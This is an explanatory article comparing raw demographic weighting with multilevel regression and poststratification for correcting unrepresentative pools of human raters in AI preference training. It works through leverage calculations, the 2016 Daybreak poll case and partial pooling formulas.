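# Multilevel regression and poststratification as an alternative to raw demographic weighting of human raters

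## Raters, demographic groups and two ways to weight them

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is a statistical method for estimating a population's opinions from an unrepresentative sample. A regression model estimates the average answer in each demographic group, relying partly on other groups' answers when a group has few respondents. The analyst then averages these estimates, weighting each by its group's share of the population. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little introduced the method in 1997, and election pollsters have since become its main users. A poll of Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election was a severe test of the method. Men made up 93% of the respondents but 47% of the electorate, and the corrected estimates agreed with those of conventional polls.

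A similar mismatch arises when people rate the output of AI models, because the raters rarely resemble the people whom the result will affect. The standard survey remedy is to give more weight to raters from under-represented groups. If such a group contains only a handful of raters, their answers can then shift the overall result. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is another way to correct the mismatch.

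### Why people rate AI models, and who the raters are

A rater is a person whose ratings or choices between AI outputs serve as data. In preference training, raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a "reward model" on those choices to predict how much raters would like a new answer, then adjusts the language model toward answers with high predicted scores.

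Public-input exercises use people's judgements to set the rules a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered the public's preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a written "constitution" and fine-tuned a model to follow it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank candidate answers to contested prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages as a result. Raters also rank finished models, as on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

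Early preference training drew on very few people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that 28 raters supplied more than 80% of the feedback in a study by Bai and colleagues. None of them was over 54. Of the 19 raters who answered demographic questions for Ouyang and colleagues, 58% were Asian and none was 65 or older. Later projects have recruited far more widely, but their pools still lean young, educated and White. The 530 PRISM raters who returned for *PRISM-X* (2026) had much the same skew as the original 1,500.

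A pool of raters can be skewed even when recruiters have demographic targets. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that a team at Meta gave a recruitment vendor explicit targets in five countries. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, which probably kept out less educated people in Brazil or Italy. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35.

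Quotas help only with the attributes they cover. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) matched its participants to US adults on gender, age and party, but 31% of them were Protestant, compared with 46% of the population. They were also more optimistic about AI than the public. OpenAI reported that several teams in a grant programme on democratic input to AI found the same optimism among people they had recruited online.

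Weighting matters because demographic groups judge differently, at least on some questions. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers from a common set. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

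The choice of raters can also change which model wins. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues drew panels of 100 raters from their data, let each panel choose its favourite model, and measured how well other people liked the choice. The models chosen by all-white US panels suited the population as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative panels, but they suited non-white participants less well. An average over everybody can hide that loss, which is a reason to keep track of groups.

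### Which projects weight their raters

Recording demographics is now fairly common in published research. Weighting by them is not.

Meta's dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, along with the raters' age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation. Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, then used an algorithm to select 2,215 raters who roughly match the targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They describe no weights. The balanced subset leaves out 1,388 raters, and education still does not match, since 41% of the subset's US raters have at least some graduate education.

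Kirk and colleagues did something similar with PRISM's 1,500 raters. Their UK and US samples were meant to match the census but did not quite do so, so they dropped participants until 243 remained in the UK sample and 230 in the US sample. This is a crude form of weighting, because dropping a rater amounts to giving that rater a weight of zero. The remaining raters' answers all count equally, but the method discards a good deal of data.

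OpenAI recruited about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, and published aggregate demographics. It acknowledges that requiring people to read English introduced selection bias, but mentions no correction for it. In *CoVal*, a later dataset from the same participants, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) score a model's answer against criteria that participants wrote and rated. They multiply each criterion's mean rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, without accounting for who those people were. They write that the shorter version of the dataset often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in the pool.

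The exception is HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models presented in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). Its 23,404 participants were recruited across 22 demographic groups. Its approach is close to the method described here, combining a hierarchical model with poststratification to US and UK census data.

On this evidence, people recommend raw demographic weighting of AI raters more often than they use it. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, and advise dataset builders to collect raters' backgrounds so that they can apply poststratification weights afterwards. They also cite an analysis by Chalkidis, which found that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds after 2022. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what companies do with the data behind their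 commercial models.

### Groups, population shares and raking

A group, or cell, is the set of raters who share a combination of demographic attributes, such as an age band and an ethnicity. Its sample share is the fraction of all raters who belong to it, and its population share is the fraction of the target population with the same attributes.

Weighting requires choosing a target population, and the wrong choice can make the results less accurate. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports on a survey of Americans who use AI assistants. Weighting them to match all US adults would have added bias by pulling the sample toward the profile of non-users. Zhang and colleagues likewise targeted generative AI users in each country, while HUMAINE uses the census. Either target can be right, depending on whose preferences the model or ranking should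 reflect.

Poststratification averages group estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the population. It needs an estimate for every group, and groups shrink quickly with each added attribute. The balanced US subset of Community Alignment has 350 raters, of whom 18% are 55 or older and about 7% are Asian. If age and ethnicity were unrelated in that subset, it would contain about four older Asian raters. Splitting them by gender would leave about two in each group, and adding education would leave some groups empty.

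Raking is the usual way around this. The analyst adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population's age distribution, then adjusts them again to match ethnicity, which slightly disturbs the age match, and repeats the cycle until every attribute matches its own total. Raking does not need the full cross-classification, so empty cells cause no trouble (*Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference*, 2026).

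Raking can still get combinations of groups wrong. A raked sample may have the right proportions of older people and Asian people but far too few older Asian people. Raking also doesn't reliably prevent extreme weights. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that weights can be so high or so low that they make the method unreliable.

### The two estimators

Let $P_j$ be the population share of group *j*, $n_j$ its number of raters, and $\bar y_j$ its observed mean answer. Let $n$ be the total number of raters.

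Raw demographic weighting multiplies each rater's answer by the group's population share divided by its sample share:

$$w_j = \frac{P_j}{n_j/n}$$

Averaging the weighted answers over all $n$ raters gives the estimate for the population. Group *j* contributes $n_j$ answers with mean $\bar y_j$, each multiplied by $w_j$, so its contribution to the average is $w_j n_j \bar y_j / n$. The sample sizes cancel, and what remains is $P_j \bar y_j$. Raw weighting is therefore the same thing as

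$$\hat\theta_{\text{raw}} = \sum_j P_j\,\bar y_j$$

The formula multiplies each group's observed mean by the group's population share and adds up the results. The number of raters in the group does not appear in it, so a group's mean gets the same weight whether it comes from four raters or four thousand.

MRP keeps the sum and changes what goes into it:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{MRP}} = \sum_j P_j\,\hat\theta_j$$

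Here $\hat\theta_j$ is a modelled mean for group *j* that balances the group's own answers against a prediction based on the other groups. This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. The model also gives an estimate for a group with no raters, for which $\bar y_j$ is undefined.

Both estimators poststratify using the same population shares. They differ only in whether they use a group's observed mean without adjustment.

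They also share a limitation. Weights on age and ethnicity correct only the mix of ages and ethnicities, not differences among people within a group. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which controlling for region, sex and age group barely reduced the systematic bias. If the older people who sign up for online rating work are more enthusiastic about AI than others their age, giving them a larger weight makes that enthusiasm count for more, and partial pooling does not remove this bias.

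### A small group of four

All the calculations that follow use the same example. A thousand raters answer the yes/no question "Is answer A better than answer B?" A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so a group's mean is the fraction of its raters who prefer A. The raters fall into five groups, four large and one very small.

| | Raters | Sample share | Population share | Raw weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
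| Each of the four large groups | 249 | 24.9% | 24% | 0.96 |
| The small group | 4 | 0.4% | 4% | 10 |

The large groups have close to the number of raters they should have, so their members get weights close to 1. The small group has a tenth of the raters it should have, so each of its four members gets a weight of 10.

Four answers give a rough estimate of a group's opinion. The observed mean can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the group is evenly split, four members drawn at random will all give the same answer one time in eight.

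Raters within real groups do disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured how far raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning agreed about toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values ran from 0.33 to 0.44, so it will often matter a good deal which raters are among the four.

MRP would treat those four answers as weak evidence and move the group's estimate toward what the other 996 raters suggest. That should reduce the leverage of each of the four, meaning how far the final estimate moves when one rater's answer changes. But if the small group really differs from the rest, the same adjustment moves its estimate away from the truth. Does pooling reduce the leverage of one small-group rater enough to matter, and how much of the group's own view does it lose?

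## How raw weighting gives one rater a large say

### The leverage of one answer

Suppose one rater in group *j* changes a no to a yes. The group has $n_j$ raters, so its observed mean rises by $1/n_j$. Raw weighting multiplies that mean by the group's population share, so the final estimate rises by

$$\ell_j = \frac{P_j}{n_j}$$

This is the leverage of one rater in group *j*. In the example, a member of the small group has leverage of 4% divided by 4, or 1 percentage point. A member of a large group has 24% divided by 249, a little under 0.1 points. If the weighted result is 50.5% for answer A, any member of the small group who chose A could reverse it by choosing B.

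The leverages within a group add up to $P_j$, and across all groups they add up to 1. The average leverage is therefore always $1/n$, or 0.1 points with a thousand raters, and weighting only moves influence from some raters to others. The four small-group raters together hold 4% of the influence, which equals their group's share of the population, but each of them holds ten times as much as the average rater.

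This concentration also makes the result noisier. If every group is evenly split on the question, chance variation in who was recruited gives the weighted result a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The 996 raters in the large groups would produce 1.5 points by themselves, and the other four would produce 1.0. (Standard deviations combine by their squares, so these do not add up to 1.8.) Those four raters, 0.4% of the total, therefore account for 30% of the variance.

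The design effect is the factor by which weighting multiplies the variance. Here it is about 1.33, so the thousand weighted raters give about as much precision as 755 unweighted ones. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) warns that a group's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its weight, so doubling the weight quadruples the contribution.

In a survey about AI regulation, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a small group of less educated respondents in India and South Africa received large weights, and the confidence intervals widened. Several findings, including a preference for safety in China and India, were statistically significant without the weights but fell just short with them. The direction of the estimates was the same in both cases.

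### Smaller groups, larger weights

The statistician Thomas Lumley argues in *Weighting surveys* (2016) that weighting by broad groups leaves too much bias, but weighting by narrow ones gives a few people extreme weights.

Suppose the analyst splits the small group by gender, and men and women each make up 2% of the population. With two men and two women, everyone's leverage stays at 1 point. With one man and three women, the man's leverage doubles to 2 points and each woman's falls to 0.67. If all four are women, the method can't produce an estimate for the men, who are 2% of the population. If four people are drawn at random from the group, the chance of a three-to-one split is 50%, and the chance that all four are the same gender is one in eight.

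Large groups also have few raters per cell once they are subdivided. Crossing six age bands, four levels of education and two genders makes 48 cells, so a group of 249 has about five raters in each. Four large groups would have 192 cells. If the cells were equally common and raters fell into them at random, about five would contain a single rater and one would be empty. A lone rater's leverage equals the cell's entire population share, which here is 0.5 points, or five times the average leverage.

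Real surveys can have far more cells than this, potentially thousands (Gelman, 2007, *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*). Replying to that article, Roderick Little (2007, *Comment*) addresses the common objection that regression models with many interactions between attributes give unstable estimates. He points out that weighting on fully crossed groups is equivalent to a model with every possible interaction and no smoothing, so it has the same problem in its most extreme form.

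### The 19-year-old in the 2016 election poll

The best-known case of one respondent having a large effect on a survey comes from election polling. In October 2016, Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* wrote about a 19-year-old Black man in Illinois who was sure he would vote for Donald Trump. He was on the panel of the Daybreak poll, run by the University of Southern California (USC) and the *Los Angeles Times*, which generally had Trump ahead when other polls did not. Cohn reported that the man sometimes had as much as 30 times the weight of the average respondent, in an article that Gelman (2016) quotes in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*.

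The panel had more than 3,200 members, according to USC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each day, the pollsters invited a seventh of them to estimate their percent chance of voting and of choosing each candidate. The published figure was a seven-day average, so it included everyone who had answered that week.

Meijer (2016) explains in *Weighting the Daybreak Poll* that the pollsters used raking, rather than weighting on fully crossed groups, to match ethnicity, sex by age, sex by education, household size by income, and reported vote in 2012. Raking gives each respondent one factor per classification and multiplies the factors together, so three factors of three multiply a respondent's weight by 27. One age band covered only people aged 18 to 21, and the pollsters put no upper limit on the weights.

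A respondent's influence on a weighted average is their share of the total weight. In a sample of 3,000, a respondent weighted at 30 times the average has 1% of the total. Meijer's population figures imply that Black men aged 18 to 21 were roughly 0.5% of adult citizens, if age and ethnicity are unrelated. At his highest weight, this one man may therefore have counted for more than his entire demographic group should have.

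In a close race, dropping a firm Trump supporter with 1% of the weight would move the margin between the candidates by about a point and Trump's share by a little over half a point. The effect among Black respondents was much larger. They made up 12.8% of the target population, so the man could hold about 8% of their weight. Cohn wrote that the man alone had been enough to lift Trump's support among Black voters into double digits.

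The pollsters accepted that the man had an effect but thought the article exaggerated it. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, said that leaving him out would move the popular-vote estimate by less than one percent. He defended leaving the weights untrimmed, since a trimmed sample might no longer properly represent young people or African Americans. He also noted that the poll's error bands widened whenever a heavily weighted person took part. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* that the panel included another heavily weighted young Black man, who strongly supported Hillary Clinton.

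The second man's answers could offset the Illinois man's only when both took part, and the Illinois man did not respond every week, which weakens the defence. Wide error bands rightly warn readers of uncertainty, but they do not improve the point estimate. The panel design made matters worse because the same people answered repeatedly. As Lumley points out, an unlucky sample then persists from one survey to the next.

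Still, the pollsters were right that one man could not explain the poll's overall error. Its final forecast had Trump winning the popular vote by 3 points, but he lost it by 2. USC later concluded that the panel had too many rural voters, as the newspaper reported in *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll 'did a great job. Shocking...'* (2017). The pollsters had sampled equally from ZIP codes, although urban ones hold more people. Adjusting for this put Clinton narrowly ahead.

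Ernie Tedeschi, an economist, had already brought the poll into line with others by removing the weights for 2012 vote and making some other changes, without trimming the remaining weights. In Data Skeptic's *Everything I've learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll*, he conceded that he might have reached the right answer by accident, since anyone can find suitable weights once they know the result. The same caution applies to USC's explanation.

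The poll's survey director, Jill Darling, worried instead that the man would recognise himself, because the article gave his age, race, gender, state and voting preference. A lone rater in a published preference dataset could be just as easy to identify.

Gelman replied that the pollsters could use MRP instead of choosing only between trimming and not trimming the weights. He suggested a regression with terms for sex combined with ethnicity and for age combined with education. The Illinois man's answers would affect all of these terms, but the effect should be small because he would be one respondent among many. Gelman wrote that the man's influence "will never be zero" but should not have been as large as it was.

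Gelman did not refit the poll, so his post includes no figure for the reduction. He also acknowledged that MRP, like weighting, cannot correct a panel that has more Trump supporters than its demographics would predict.

### Weights in preference training

The same weights can also be applied to a model's training data. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this by copying labels. They simulated a population in which half the people are quicker than the other half to see a tweet as offensive. Only three of the nine annotators for each tweet came from the quicker half, so they entered those three people's labels twice.

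A classifier trained on the adjusted data estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced pool. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the adjustment improved results only on the most ambiguous tweets. But this adjustment added only one extra copy, whereas in the thousand-rater example the same procedure would enter each small-group rater's labels ten times, including any mistakes.

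*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) describes a newer method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), that takes its weights from a lottery. The method borrows from sortition, the random selection of members for a citizens' assembly.

Sana and colleagues set quotas so that a panel of 145 raters would roughly match US adults on seven attributes, including age, ethnicity, education and religion. An algorithm called LEXIMIN then assigned probabilities to a set of panels that met the quotas, making the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. A rater's selection probability is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include that rater. People with scarce attributes tend to have higher selection probabilities because the quotas cannot be met without them.

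The selection probability becomes the rater's weight in training. DemPO divides this weight among the rater's comparisons, so people who rated more answers do not gain extra influence.

With one set of non-overlapping groups, this is equivalent to raw weighting. In the thousand-rater example, a panel of 100 would need all four raters from the small group. They would be certain of a place, while the average rater would have a one in ten chance, so each of the four would again have ten times the average weight.

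Sana and colleagues trained Llama models on 57,750 pairs of answers from 1,394 raters in the PRISM data. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed the constitution from *Collective Constitutional AI*. For the largest model (8 billion parameters), training with selection weights beat unweighted training in 52.0% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4%). Training only on one panel of 145 raters, drawn by the lottery, beat unweighted training in 61.8% of comparisons.

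The gain from selection weights is small, and demographics may not account for all of it. The paper describes giving prolific and less active raters equal influence in both DemPO versions, but not in the unweighted baseline.

The single panel's larger gain is harder to interpret. Training on a panel has the same objective as training with selection weights when averaged over every panel the lottery might draw, so better representation on average cannot explain why the panel did so much better. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel for training, so luck may have played a part. The panel also supplied just 5,737 pairs, so the model saw each one about 20 times instead of twice. Shortening the training by over a third left the ranking unchanged, but the model still saw each pair about 12 times.

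A single rater can have at most 9.6 times the mean weight, or 0.7% of the training objective. This is because the selection probabilities add up to the panel size, so they average 145 divided by 1,394, or about 0.104, and none can exceed 1. The paper does not report the largest weight, and it mentions clipping large weights only as an option. It also does not measure how far one rater's answers move the trained model's behaviour.

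Some raters may have come close to the bound. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) studied nine real selections for citizens' assemblies. In four, the quotas forced at least one volunteer's selection probability to 1, whichever algorithm was used. They also explain that LEXIMIN raises low probabilities without restraining high ones. Sana and colleagues chose a panel of 145 because it was the largest that could satisfy their quotas. If a shortage of people in one category set that limit, those people were probably on nearly every panel.

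### Unusual, careless and hostile raters

The leverage formula contains only a population share and a number of raters. An honest rater with an unusual opinion, a careless rater and a hostile rater in the same group therefore all have the same leverage, although they cause different errors.

As far as anyone knows, the man in Illinois was honest. Some young Black men supported Trump, and a poll that excluded them all would also have been wrong. If honest raters are drawn at random from their group, their average rating may be above or below the group's true average, but the error tends to shrink as more raters are added.

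A careless rater who clicks at random pulls the group's result toward an even split. Suppose 90% of the small group prefer answer A. If one of its four raters clicks at random, the group's expected mean falls from 90% to 80%, and the overall estimate drops by 0.4 points. Recruiting more people does not help if the same proportion of them are careless. Repeated questions may help find such raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses a rater's inconsistent answers as a sign that the recorded preferences may not be valid.

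A hostile rater tries to push the result in a chosen direction, so their errors do not cancel out over many questions. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a related problem, in which labelers misreport their preferences to steer the trained model. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

On a single yes/no question, a rater who wants A to win has no reason to lie, because voting for A is already the best option. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rater can gain by exaggerating. For example, a rater from a small group who thinks an answer deserves 60 can enter 100 instead, which raises the overall mean by 0.4 points. Hostile raters can do more if they work together or falsely claim to belong to a small group.

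When one rater in a group of four disagrees with the other three, the analyst usually cannot tell from that answer whether the rater honestly holds an unusual view, is careless or is hostile. A method that reduces the influence of everyone in the group limits the damage from careless and hostile raters without identifying them, but it also gives less weight to honest raters with unusual views.

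## How multilevel regression and poststratification works

MRP combines poststratification with small-area estimation, which uses regression to estimate averages for places or subgroups with few respondents. Gelman and Little (1997) applied this combination to US pre-election polls in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*. They grouped respondents by state and the usual demographic attributes, and compared their estimates with the election result in each state. Their model could handle far more groups than classical methods, so it could use more detailed population data.

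### From attributes to a population estimate

The analyst starts by choosing the attributes that define the groups. Each attribute must be recorded in the same categories for both the raters and the population. *Introduction to MRP*, a tutorial based on a 2018 US political survey, therefore leaves out religion, which the survey recorded but the census data did not. It also moves respondents who identified as Middle Eastern into "Other", because the census data had no such category.

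The analyst then fits a multilevel, or hierarchical, model to the answers. The model estimates the average answer in each group and how much those averages vary between groups. The more they vary, the more weight the model gives to a group's own answers.

The analyst uses this model to predict an average for every group in the population, including groups with no raters. The tutorial combines 50 states, six age bands, two genders, four ethnicities and five levels of education, which makes 12,000 groups. Its sample has 5,000 people, so at least 7,000 groups have no respondents. The model can still make a prediction for, say, Hispanic women in their sixties with a postgraduate degree in Vermont, because other respondents share each of those attributes.

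Leaving out groups with no one in the sample can make MRP's confidence intervals unreliable. In simulations from *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Si, 2020), a version of MRP that averaged only over the groups present in the sample had small standard errors, but its confidence intervals missed the true value too often.

Finally, the analyst poststratifies the predictions.

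### Pooling toward a common mean

The simplest multilevel model uses group membership and nothing else. In his 2007 article on survey weighting, Gelman writes it in two lines, which in the notation used here are

$$\bar y_j \sim N\!\left(\theta_j,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n_j}\right)$$

$$\theta_j \sim N(\mu,\ \tau^2)$$

In the first line, a group's observed mean varies around its true mean $\theta_j$. The variance of answers within a group is $\sigma^2$, and dividing it by the number of raters in the group gives the sampling variance of the group's mean. In the second line, the true means vary around a common mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the between-group spread.

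Given $\sigma$ and $\tau$, the model's estimate for a group is a compromise between its own mean and the common mean:

$$\hat\theta_j = \lambda_j\,\bar y_j + (1-\lambda_j)\,\hat\mu, \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j}$$

The pooling factor $\lambda_j$ is the share of the estimate that comes from the group's own raters. A group's observed mean can differ from the common mean because the group really is different (variance $\tau^2$) or because of chance in who was recruited (variance $\sigma^2/n_j$). The pooling factor is the first variance divided by the sum of the two, $\lambda_j = \tau^2 / (\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j)$.

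Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $n_j/\tau^2$ gives a form that is easier to use:

$$\lambda_j = \frac{n_j}{n_j + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

For the thousand-rater example, let $\sigma^2$ be 0.25, the variance of an evenly split yes/no question. Let $\tau$ be 0.10, which puts the true preferences of about two-thirds of groups within 10 percentage points of the common mean. Then $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 25, so the common mean counts for as much as 25 raters from the group. A group of four raters has a pooling factor of 4/29, or about 0.14, and a group of 249 has a pooling factor of 249/274, or about 0.91. A group with no raters has a pooling factor of zero, so its estimate is the common mean.

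Now suppose that all four raters in the small group choose A, while the large groups split evenly. The common mean comes out at 51.8%. That is higher than the 50.2% of all thousand raters who chose A, because the common mean is closer to an average of groups than to an average of people. Each group counts toward it in proportion to $1/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j)$, which gives the small group 3.7% of the total although it has only 0.4% of the raters. The small group's estimate is then

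$$0.138 \times 100\% + 0.862 \times 51.8\% \approx 58\%$$

| | Small group | Each large group | Population estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 100% | 50% | 50.2% |
| Raw weighting | 100% | 50% | 52.0% |
| MRP | 58% | 50.2% | 50.5% |

The four unanimous raters raise the result two points above an even split under raw weighting and half a point above it under MRP.

An estimate of 58% is reasonable for a group whose four raters all agreed if group preferences rarely differ from the common mean by more than 20 points. Under that assumption, a unanimous group is very unlikely, and the four answers are much more likely to have matched by chance. The estimate is less reliable if the assumption is wrong.

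### Learning the between-group spread

The analyst has to estimate $\tau$ from the data. Observed group means vary more than the true means because they include sampling noise, so the estimate is roughly the observed variation minus the variation due to noise.

Suppose instead that the four large groups gave A 40%, 47%, 53% and 60%. The standard deviation of these means is 8.5 points, and sampling noise in a group of 249 has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the means leaves about 63, so $\tau$ is about 8 points.

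A standard deviation estimated from only four groups is imprecise. Under the normal model, a 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ runs from about 4 to 32 points, so the small group's pooling factor could be anything from 0.02 to 0.62. Forty groups of the same size with the same scatter would narrow the interval to about 6 to 10 points and the pooling factor to between 0.06 and 0.15.

The estimate of $\tau$ can also fall to zero. In the thousand-rater example, the large groups agree exactly with one another, and the small group, though unanimous, is only about two standard errors away from them. A maximum-likelihood fit to those answers alone would put $\tau$ at zero and give every group the same estimate, 50.2%. The value of 0.10 must therefore come from somewhere else, such as earlier questions on which similar groups differed by about that much.

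The choice matters far more for the small group than for the population:

| Between-group spread (τ) | Pooling factor of the small group | Small-group estimate | Population estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 53% | 50.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 58% | 50.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.39 | 72% | 51.0% |

A rough value of $\tau$ is enough for an analyst who only wants to know which answer the population prefers, but publishing the small group's estimate separately requires a more accurate value.

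In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) shows the same difficulty in data on coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions test. With results from eight schools, most of the plausible values for the between-school spread were below 20 points. With only the first three schools, the range extended to unrealistically large values, which would lead to too little pooling. The data can also never rule out a spread of zero.

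The remedy is to give $\tau$ a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the analyst sees the data. Gelman recommended a flat prior in general, but with fewer than about five groups he preferred one that makes very large values unlikely. He warned against the popular inverse-gamma prior, which looked neutral but was concentrated near zero and largely determined the result. A later post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal prior, which makes large values even less likely. It also describes priors that keep a single best estimate of $\tau$ from being exactly zero.

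### Which groups count as related

Most applications of MRP pull each small group toward a regression prediction based on the group's attributes, because pulling every group toward one common mean wastes information. For example, older people's answers and Asian people's answers both help predict how older Asian people would answer. Si shows that the pooling formula keeps the same form, with the prediction in place of $\hat\mu$.

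For yes/no answers the regression is usually logistic:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\!\left(\alpha + a^{\text{age}}_{[i]} + a^{\text{ethnicity}}_{[i]} + a^{\text{education}}_{[i]}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall level, and the other terms are the effects of rater *i*'s age band, ethnicity and education. The inverse logit function turns the sum of all these terms into a probability, so a sum of 0 becomes 50%, 0.41 becomes 60% and 0.81 becomes 69%.

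Adding effects in this way keeps the model small. *Poststratification*, part of the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, gives the example of four age bands, two sexes, five income brackets and 50 states, which make 2,000 groups but only 61 effects.

The model now applies partial pooling to the effects. The age effects come from a normal distribution centred on zero with its own spread, the ethnicity effects from another, and so on. *Introduction to MRP* illustrates the benefit with a survey that includes ten Hispanic respondents, none of whom supports a proposal. An ordinary logistic regression would estimate an effect of minus infinity, as if no Hispanic person supported it. The multilevel model estimates a moderate negative effect.

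An attribute with only two categories gives almost no information about how much effects vary across categories, so both guides treat sex or gender as an ordinary regression term. An analyst who divides raters into just two ethnic categories, White and other, would face the same problem.

A small group's estimate depends partly on how other raters who share its attributes answered. Suppose the four raters in the example are older Asian people, and that elsewhere in the sample 50% of younger White raters, 60% of older White raters and 60% of younger Asian raters choose A. Being older adds 0.41 to the sum and being Asian adds another 0.41, so the prediction for older Asian raters is 69%. If all four choose A, the group's estimate is about 73% with a pooling factor of 0.14. If only 40% of older White raters and 40% of younger Asian raters had chosen A, the prediction would have been 31%, and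 the same four answers would have produced an estimate of about 40%.

Groups are "related" only if they share an attribute in the model, and other demographic similarities have no effect on the estimate. If the analyst left ethnicity out, the estimate for the four raters' group would move toward the average for older people in general, most of whom may be White.

Additive effects also assume that age makes the same difference, on the logit scale, within every ethnicity. An additive model has no term specific to older Asian raters. The group's estimate is the sum of the age and ethnicity effects, which the group's own answers change only slightly because many other people's answers also determine them. An interaction between age and ethnicity gives each combination its own adjustment, which the model pulls toward zero. The spread of these adjustments serves as $\tau$ in the pooling formula.

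Gelman (2009), in *Discussion of “Weighting and prediction in sample surveys,” by R. J. Little*, suggests including an effect for each attribute, with two-way interactions where necessary. Ghitza and Gelman (2013), in *Deep Interactions with MRP*, use deeper interactions to estimate turnout and voting in small subgroups in two presidential elections.

How much an interaction matters depends on the question. In the tutorial's survey question on whether employers may refuse to cover abortion in insurance plans, the ethnicity effects had a spread equivalent to about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the interactions between education and ethnicity. For that question, the separate effects of ethnicity and education were nearly as informative without their interaction as with it.

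The model can also use facts about a group from outside the survey. For US states, the tutorial adds the region and the Republican vote share in 2016. A small national survey may include nobody from Wyoming. These two facts then determine how the model predicts Wyoming will differ from other states.

### What has to be true

MRP, like raw weighting, assumes that the raters in a group resemble the other members of that group. Gelman describes this as simple random sampling within each cell. Si gives a slightly looser condition, that either everyone in the group is equally likely to take part or those who take part would answer like those who do not.

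Partial pooling does not make raters similar to non-raters in the same group, but it lets the analyst use finer groups, in which the two may be more alike. For example, older raters may be more like older non-raters who also share their level of education and experience with AI. A multilevel model can include these attributes without estimating each group from only its own few answers.

The analyst must also know how many people in the population have each combination of attributes. Census tables often give the totals for each attribute but not for detailed combinations. For a survey of New York City, Gelman had population data from about 2,000 residents a year. That was enough to estimate the share who were, for example, White women, but not the share who were also married, aged 30 to 45 and without a high-school diploma. Raking can estimate the missing counts by assuming that the attributes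 interact as little as the known totals allow.

Poststratification is harder when it uses attributes that no census records. If the target population is people who use AI assistants, even the basic totals have to come from another survey. *Embedded multilevel regression and poststratification* (Li and Si, 2022) compares three ways to estimate missing counts and carry the resulting uncertainty into the final estimate. All three use the sample to estimate how the missing attribute relates to the known ones. If the missing attribute affects who takes part, that relationship may be wrong for the population, and some bias remains.

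Lastly, the attributes have to predict the answers. Valliant (2020) found that MRP gave biased estimates of population means and did worse than other methods. Si repeated the analysis and found that the attributes were only weakly related to the answers and that the model had pulled the group estimates too close to the overall mean. In Si's simulations with a correctly specified model, MRP using all the population's groups was among the best methods tested, especially for subgroups. But an analyst with real data does not know the correct model, so these simulations do not refute Valliant's finding.

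### The Xbox poll

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known demonstration of MRP on a very skewed sample. Its data came from a daily poll on the Xbox gaming platform, which collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people over the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. The respondents were overwhelmingly male, and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19% of voters. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

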